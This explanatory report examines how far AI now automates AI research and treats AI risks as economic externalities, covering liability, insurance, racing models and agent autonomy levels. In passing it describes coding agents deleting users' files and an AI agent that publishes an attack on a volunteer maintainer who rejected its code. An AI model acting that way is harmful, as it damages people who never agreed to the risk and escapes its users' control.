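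Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rating scale may also partly explain the steep rise. If Claude's share of the work on many tasks grew from 45% to 55%, those tasks could all move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, even though Claude's contribution had grown only modestly.

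Other companies publish less. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, Chan and colleagues note. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI had said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows that OpenAI thinks the AI labour is worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much research the company gets in return.

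### Speed of the work

In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But METR also found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates. In METR's 2026 survey, for example, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

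In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic gave the same rough figure in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

The question covered only projects that employees would have worked on anyway, which excludes those that became worthwhile because of AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic lists this among the work that would not have happened without Claude, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the gain.

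Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. METR (2026) was more critical of a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size and question framing, among other things, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

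Anthropic has also compared Claude with people on particular research tasks.

| Task | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Make the training code for a small AI model run faster | Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold | The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
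| Find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one | Agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models |
| Suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour | Claude's suggestion was better 64% of the time | Claude judged the answers, and the researcher's choice was known to be poor |

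Anthropic also checked 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, which makes the last result look much weaker. If researchers chose badly at one step in ten and well at the rest, Claude's suggestion would be better than theirs at about 24% of steps. Claude could therefore be a useful adviser to a researcher who is stuck, but a laboratory would do worse if it let Claude make every decision.

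In the first two tasks, people set the goal and decided how to score the results. AI systems can try many solutions to such a problem and keep whichever scores best. Research is harder to automate when it includes deciding what counts as a good answer.

### An independent test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike the data it is suited to. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The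 researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Humans helped only with matters such as fixing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about error loops expected the agents to get stuck in one.

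But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas, then abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Both agents asked AI reviewers for comments, but responded to serious criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. They spent less than half of their budgets for the model.

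Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have biased them. Such biases probably do not explain the low scores, because the agents' own reviewing tool found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the failures recurred. They plan to test some newer models, which may do better.

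It is less clear how much this weakness would slow AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much the development of leading models depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The transformer was an exception, and ideas that important come years apart. If Anthropic is right, agents that fail as independent scientists could still do most of the work of developing the next model.

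Anthropic goes further and argues that progress would undergo "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person could steer far more work. This doesn't follow, because people's choices would be a bottleneck. Research would not keep getting faster unless people also chose faster or handed over some of the choices. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

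### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to test whether AI progress could accelerate without more researchers or chips. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Their test multiplies the strengths of three links in the loop:

returns to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

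If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

They use their rough estimate of 1 for the returns to research effort, which means that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). Progress therefore slows unless those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort.

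The required response is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which Cunningham and colleagues express as 15% more research effort for each ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

They then estimate the actual gain per point, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, compounded. At this rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, short of the 100% threshold. To reach that threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the 16 points.

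The comparison is sensitive to every input. The table shows several alternatives, converted to compound growth per ECI point. This conversion raises the threshold from 15% to about 17%.

| Assumption | Research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Threshold, with returns to research of 1 | 17% |
| Threshold, with returns to research of 2.1 | 8% |
| Fourfold gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% |
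| Twofold gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 4% |
| Fourfold gain in labour alone, with labour weighted at one-third of research effort | 3% |
| Fourfold gain, all of it in the last eight points | 19% |

The value of 1 for returns to research relies on an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024. It also leaves out the compute that runs AI researchers, because companies don't publish what they spend on it. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies returns of 2.1, and at that value a fourfold gain in productivity would pass the test.

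Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 their best-measured input. It comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption, since some algorithms help much more on large computing budgets. If training compute stopped growing, a doubling of efficiency might add fewer than 4.5 points, and each point would then have to contribute more research effort.

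The fourfold gain is the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. Employees estimated it themselves, and it describes what they produce, whereas research effort also includes the compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of one-third, so a fourfold increase in labour raises research effort by only about 60%. The figures also don't match, because employees were estimating the effect of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

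However, 9% is an average over more than a year, so the current value may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. At Anthropic, code per engineer began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the current value would exceed the threshold, although weighting labour at one-third would bring it back down to about 6%. The calculation therefore suggests that the loop is still too weak, but cannot rule out that it has recently become strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much productivity rises with each gain in capability, because the result would replace the least reliable figure in the calculation.

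### Has acceleration begun?

Faster improvement in the models would be more direct evidence. Anthropic points to METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models can complete half the time. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But Chan and colleagues date the faster trend to 2024, and Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so AI coders can hardly have started it. They may have helped sustain it since, but companies were also increasing their training compute throughout. METR also found that the task length for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

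Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical and sees the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In September, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also quotes Anthropic as saying that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves".

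These statements can be reconciled, because recursive self-improvement does not require progress to get faster, and progress could also have sped up by 50% without doubling. Amodei's claim is well supported if he means that AI now does a substantial part of AI research, but the published evidence does not support the claim that recursive self-improvement can already sustain acceleration by itself.

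Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but judge that gains from newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this rather than measuring the gain again, so their judgement depends on the same self-reported gain and on the expectation that each new model will add more than the last. That expectation is plausible, given how quickly Claude's share of the work has risen, but nobody has measured how much research each ECI point now adds.

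AI research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it, a possibility that METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in January 2026 that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

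OpenAI's disclosures illustrate the difficulty. In July 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page system card. Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly and to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to its employees' access. Those evaluators could check Claude's current ratings of its own work.

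## Which effects of AI count as externalities

An externality is a benefit or cost of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it and that the decision-maker does not take into account. The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which includes the effects on everyone else. He observed that industrialists are generally interested only in the private net product. Self-interest therefore tends to direct resources to their most valuable uses when the two products are equal, but not when they differ.

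Pollution is the traditional example of a negative externality (Helbling, 2010, *What Are Externalities?*). A factory owner counts the cost of wages and fuel but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay those bills. Research is a common example of a positive externality. One company pays for it and others build on the results, so companies do less of it than would be best for society.

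If the factory owner had to compensate the neighbours in full, the smoke would still harm them, but it would not be an externality because the owner would count the harm as a cost. Economists call this internalising the cost. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* applies the same reasoning to driving. The price of fuel leaves out environmental damage, and the most obvious correction would be to make drivers pay everyone they harm.

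### Effects the definition leaves out

If a programmer pays for a coding agent knowing that it sometimes deletes files, and it deletes hers, her loss is not an externality, because she agreed to the risk and could weigh it against the price. If the seller hid the risk, she did not consent to it, but the problem is deception or poor information between buyer and seller rather than an externality. If the files belonged to her clients, who had not agreed to the risk, their loss is an externality unless she or the seller has to compensate them.

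A paying customer's benefit is not an externality. Someone who pays $20 for a service worth $200 to her gains $180, and that gain is her reason for buying.

Some effects work only through prices. When an AI company buys more memory chips, the price may rise for other buyers, but the sellers gain what those buyers lose. Economists call such effects pecuniary externalities and usually treat them separately from what Helbling calls technical externalities, which change what other people can produce or consume. Price effects can make some people much poorer, but in a well-functioning market they don't make society as a whole poorer.

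Whether a loss is an externality depends on who bears it and whether the decision-maker takes it into account, regardless of how likely it is. A company that spends its own money on a model that may fail takes a risk without imposing one on anyone else. A data centre's noise can be an externality even when it is entirely predictable.

### Five cases

Suppose AI gives a translator's clients a cheaper alternative, and her income for the same work falls from $50,000 to $35,000. She loses $15,000 and her clients save the same amount, so this is a price effect and not an externality in the strict sense. It may still justify redistributing income. The case is less clear if she cannot find work at all, because the economy then loses her output and taxpayers may have to support her. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, count mass unemployment among the possible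 social damages of AI. Even a pure price effect can make an economy less efficient if workers cannot insure themselves against it.

A simpler case is a volunteer who maintains open-source software and rejects a change proposed by someone else's AI agent. The agent keeps arguing, then publishes an attack on her. She loses time and perhaps some of her reputation, but has no contract with the agent's owner and receives no payment. Her agreement to review code, which she gave by inviting contributions, did not extend to harassment. Her losses are a negative externality if the owner ignores them.

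Noise and exhaust from a data centre's backup generators are externalities for a nearby household, like the smoke in Helbling's example of a home near a smokestack. If the company had paid the household to accept the noise, the noise would not be an externality. A higher electricity bill is merely a price effect if the data centre pays the full cost of the power and grid connections it uses. But if the utility spreads the cost of new power lines over all its customers, the company pays less than the cost it causes, and its neighbours bear some of the difference.

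A published proof that anyone may use creates a positive externality. It is a public good, because one mathematician's use of it leaves as much for the next and the publisher cannot exclude people who have not paid. Whoever paid for the proof may gain reputation from it, which is a private benefit. The proof can also create a negative externality if it contains an error that other people have to spend months finding.

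A small risk of catastrophe can be an externality even if no catastrophe ever happens. People who face a 1% chance of losing their homes are worse off than people who don't, since they would have to pay more for insurance. But the risk is an externality only to the extent that whoever takes it imposes it on others without counting their expected losses. If everyone at risk fairly and knowingly accepted it in exchange for shared benefits, it could be a terrible gamble without being an externality.

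### Why developers may do too little

Companies that ignore external benefits do too little of whatever produces them. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated from data on American business from 1948 to 2001 that innovators receive about 2.2% of the social gain from innovation. Alternative assumptions gave 1.3% to 3.3%. Innovators keep about 7% of the savings from an innovation at first, and that share shrinks by about a fifth each year as patents expire and rivals imitate the product or replace it.

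This figure is not a direct measure of externalities. Nordhaus counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so innovators also recover their ordinary costs. Most of the remaining gain goes to customers through lower prices, and many of those customers are parties to a sale rather than third parties. But a company deciding whether to start a project has little reason to count gains it cannot charge for, whoever receives them. For example, a company would abandon a new diagnostic tool that would cost $2 billion to develop and bring society $40 billion in benefits if rivals would copy it so quickly that the company could earn only $1 billion.

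Nordhaus expected innovators to have particular trouble profiting from information, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once required a massive investment in scholars and editors, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free. AI developers may have the same trouble, since openly available models recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

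AI companies can spend too much on getting ahead of rivals and too little on work they cannot sell, such as safety research that anyone may use. A company that releases a model three months before its rivals may earn a large profit, much of it from customers the rivals would otherwise have had, while society gets such a model only three months sooner.

### A release that pays only for the firm

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion would gain $30 billion by releasing an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

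| | For the firm | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Balance | +$20 billion | −$20 billion |

The firm goes ahead with the release even if it knows the odds and the courts would make it pay everything it has. It would do so at any probability of disaster below 3%, but the release is worthwhile for society only below 0.6%. A firm worth $100 billion with the same opportunity would accept a risk of up to 30%, because it would have less to lose.

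The firm also takes too few precautions. Halving the risk would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion but the firm's expected loss by only $5 billion, so it would refuse to pay $6 billion for a safeguard worth $25 billion to society.

The table leaves out benefits to customers and outsiders. If those benefits exceed $20 billion, society gains from the release despite the risk. Nordhaus's average would imply total gains of roughly $1.4 trillion from an innovation that earned its maker $30 billion in extra profit, which would far outweigh the expected harm. But that figure is the value of having the innovation at all. If a rival were about to release an equally useful and safer system, this release would only bring the benefits a few months earlier. So the example shows why a firm might accept too much risk, but not that AI firms usually do.

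### Formal models of the problem

Economists and philosophers have modelled parts of this problem more fully: how fast firms adopt a risky technology, how competition affects safety, and how much risk a society should accept for growth.

#### Adopting a technology before its risks are known

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will come.

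The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. In one illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because faster improvement means an irreversible disaster would do more damage, while a short delay loses little of the long-term benefit. When damages are small relative to output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

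Firms deciding when to adopt AI follow the same rule as a social planner, except that each counts only the damage it would bear itself. The rest of the damage is an externality, so firms adopt too early and may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation written by AI could do great harm to a democracy while earning money for the social media platforms that carry it.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and early trials in a few sectors could be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this. The model also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% a year in the illustration, so it cannot represent the growth that an intelligence explosion might bring.

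#### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

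Each team weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster if it does win. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and there are n teams, each chooses

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams would raise it to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams would reduce it to zero.

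With two teams and full enmity, each team has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of success if it wins, so its expected payoff is ¼. If both chose full safety, each would get ½. Neither team chooses full safety alone, because it would give up much of its chance of winning. Each team's cut in safety therefore lowers the other's expected payoff.

More information can make the race more dangerous. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader whose rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that reducing enmity always reduces the risk, and that reducing the number of teams usually does too, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability.

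The model includes only the competing teams, and each team counts only its own payoff, so the model explains how competitors harm one another but does not measure the harm to everyone else. It also assumes that the first AI determines the entire outcome and that a team can always move faster by being less safe. If unsafe systems lost customers or needed expensive repairs, competition could reward safety instead. The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts about real laboratories.

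#### Choosing for everyone at once

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a yearly extinction risk δ. A single planner decides how long to use it. Everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk, so the number of people cancels out of the calculation.

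The planner weighs growth against the value of life. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and the planner keeps using AI until the ratio equals g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner should start using AI. With 10% growth and a 2% risk, g/δ is 5, which is already below six, so the planner should not use AI at all.

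How long to continue depends on how much good extra consumption does. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth.

| How well-being depends on consumption | Yearly risk | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| It approaches an upper limit | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| Either | 2% | 0 | None | 0% |

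Jones also considers a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite but carries a one-time risk of extinction. With the upper limit used in the table, the planner should accept a risk of at most about 7%, because infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of well-being. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30%.

None of these risks is an externality, even the 33% one, because the planner counts every loss and the people at risk are the ones who gain. The same risks become externalities when a company makes the decision and counts only its own gains and losses. The company's leaders might die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to count their own lives but not everyone else's.

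The single planner is also the model's main limitation. The blog post *Modifying Jones AI dilemma model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Jones notes that even if society could, people would disagree, since poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and might accept more risk. He describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as made up. His model also leaves out spending on safety, and such spending might make it best to wait. It treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people consider the chance of extinction much worse.

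### How to make the decider bear the cost

In principle, the people affected could bargain with the decider. As Helbling explains, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that this can solve the problem without a tax. For instance, a landlord might pay a polluter to cut its smoke if cleaner air raised rents by more than the payment. Bargaining requires clear property rights, low costs of reaching an agreement, and good information on both sides. A data centre and a few neighbours might meet these conditions, but billions of people cannot negotiate with an AI company over a risk that neither side can measure.

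#### Taxes

Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others. For the $30 billion release, the firm already bears $10 billion of the $50 billion expected harm, so the correct tax is $40 billion. With the tax, the firm would lose $20 billion by going ahead, the same amount society would lose, so it would cancel the release. The same reasoning supports subsidies for activities with positive externalities, such as basic research.

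Acemoglu and Lensman derive a similar tax for each sector, equal to the difference between expected social and private damages. Their illustration assumes that the technology improves by 2.6% a year, that a sector's damages are four times its output, and that its firms take half of those damages into account. The sector would at first owe about 71% of its output each year. The tax then tends to fall as a disaster looks less likely, though growth in the technology's power pushes it up.

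Setting the right tax is difficult because regulators have to estimate the risk beforehand. If they thought the chance of catastrophe in the $30 billion example was 0.1% instead of 1%, they would set the tax at $4 billion and the firm would proceed. A single tax for all sectors also fails when the most harmful uses cost their adopters the least, because it can delay adoption but not change its order. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of high-risk ones until a disaster looks unlikely enough. This requires less precise knowledge than a tax for each sector, but regulators must still know which sectors are dangerous.

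#### Liability

Liability makes a company pay after the harm has happened. Regulators don't have to estimate the odds of harm in advance, and the company, which knows most about its own system, has a reason to do so. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models a choice between two competing technologies with uncertain harms and finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. The best approach depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits.

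Liability does not work well in the $30 billion example because the firm cannot pay $5 trillion. Liability also fails when victims cannot prove who caused the harm, and proving this may be harder when several AI agents acted without a person approving each step. Under negligence rules, victims must also show that the firm was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the firm still cannot pay damages that exceed its resources.

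One proposal is to charge companies for near misses, accidents that did limited damage but could have become catastrophes. Suppose the release in the example also has a 10% chance of a near miss. If a court charged $400 billion for one, the firm's expected costs would rise by $40 billion, and it could pay the charge. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to expand punitive damages for this purpose, while others would limit or bar them to make liability easier to insure. Weil's proposal addresses the limit on what a company can pay, but it would work only if near misses are common enough and courts can tell how close each one came to catastrophe.

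*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers should face strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, the developer's payments would be capped, and no one else would be liable. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but any harm above it remains an externality. In the example, a $500 billion cap would cut the firm's expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, giving it even less reason for caution.

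#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay a premium beforehand instead of facing an uncertain loss that it can escape through bankruptcy. Full cover, priced at the expected cost of the harm, would cost $50 billion, so the firm would not release the system. A safeguard that halved the risk would halve the premium to $25 billion, and the firm could then release the system at a profit if the safeguard cost less than $5 billion.

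This works only if insurers can tell which safeguards reduce the risk. Otherwise a firm pays the same premium whether or not it is careful, and insurance can make it less careful by covering its losses (moral hazard). *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that a mature market will tie AI premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurance now does. But cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security controls work best, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires, and insurers of AI catastrophes would have far fewer past losses to learn from.

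Insurers also need enough money to pay claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an industry mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by the AI companies it insures. Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Their investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If a company still could not pay, the rest of the industry could cover the remainder.

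A mutual insurer would give each AI company a reason to check its rivals' safety, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But there are few companies to share the losses. Five firms worth $1 trillion each could cover a $5 trillion loss only by spending everything they had, and a catastrophe that turned the public against AI might make all five worth much less when the claims arrived. Investors' money would help with a loss of that size, but not with extinction. Extinction would leave nobody to claim compensation, so neither liability nor insurance could make a company pay for it afterwards, and any charge or restriction has to apply before the company releases its system.

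## Why greater autonomy is expected to enlarge external effects

How much taxation, liability or insurance AI needs depends on how much it harms outsiders. Many AI researchers expect this harm to grow as AI systems become more capable and people supervise them less, and their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is how well a system can perform a task, generality is the range of tasks it can perform, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. A chess program that analyses positions better than any grandmaster is very capable, but it has no generality, and it has no autonomy because the player decides whether to make the move it suggests. A trading program may follow only a few rules, yet it can buy and sell shares all day without anyone approving the orders.

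The trading program can do far more harm to outsiders. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

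| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important step |
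| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels. Suppose a user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. A level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. A level 4 agent chooses the sources and data itself and stops only to ask for a password or for approval of the report's format. A level 5 agent delivers the finished report without asking the user anything.

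Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes an earlier scheme in which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as AI progresses. The two views are compatible because capability limits how much autonomy is useful, and developers decide how much to grant.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls. At the lowest level the model only produces output, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. An agent that writes its own code but asks permission before each run would be at or near the top of this scale, but no higher than level 4 in the table. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is more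 plausible if "fully autonomous" means that the user cannot step in than if it means that the agent writes and runs code.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the broader idea of agency. They list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
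- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

A search engine has little agency because someone writing a literature review still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. A system that produces the whole review from a topic has more agency. Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. A factory robot has a lot of autonomy but very little agency, because it can work for long periods without an operator but only carries out its intended task inside the factory.

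### The argument in four premises

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned that growing capability and autonomy "may soon massively amplify AI's impact". The paper has 25 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar claim about autonomy alone: the more control a user gives up to an agent, the more risks arise. Neither paper sets the argument out formally, but it has four premises:

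1. Stakes: as systems become more capable, each of their actions matters more.
2. Delegation: as systems become more autonomous, each human decision leads to more actions, and people review fewer of them.
3. Spillover: those who deploy agents bear only part of the result.
4. Lag: error rates and safeguards don't improve fast enough to offset the other three.

Bengio and colleagues expect AI to have larger effects as it matches human workers in ability and cost, because people will then use it much more widely. They think competition may push companies, governments and armies to cut back on expensive human checks, and they fear that those who profit will leave society to deal with the consequences. They also think safety problems are unlikely to solve themselves as systems improve. When they wrote, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

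Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and the writing about them, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They classified these effects by reasoning and did not measure harm. Many of the risks they describe fall on the user, who chose the agent. For instance, an agent could empty its user's bank account. Other risks reach outsiders, as when an agent with access to phone calls publishes what the callers said in confidence. Their paper therefore supports the delegation premise better than the spillover premise.

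### A formula for external harm

The four premises correspond roughly to the terms of a simple product:

external harm = actions × harmful share × harm per harmful action × share borne by others

The harmful share is the fraction of actions that do harm. The last term counts only harm that the deployer does not have to pay for or otherwise take into account. The two middle terms come from ordinary risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of a bad event by its severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agent safety this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also treats probability and severity separately, because an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

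Suppose a company's agent becomes ten times as reliable, and the company uses it for a hundred times as many actions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful share | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful actions per month | 10 | 100 |
| Harm per harmful action | $100 | $100 |
| Share borne by others | 50% | 50% |
| External harm per month | $500 | $5,000 |

External harm rises tenfold even though each action is ten times less likely to do harm. To keep it at $500, the share of actions that do harm would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%. If greater capability also raised the harm from each harmful action to $1,000, the share would have to fall a thousandfold, to 0.001%.

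The share of an agent's actions that cause harm depends on human review as well as on the agent. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its actions and a reviewer catches nine out of ten, 0.1% of its actions cause harm. If the company then stops reviewing, the agent's own rate of harmful mistakes has to fall from 1% to 0.1% to keep that share the same.

Rare disasters also become more frequent as an agent takes more actions. If one action in 100,000 causes a disaster, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month will cause one about every eight years on average, while an agent that takes 100,000 will cause one a month.

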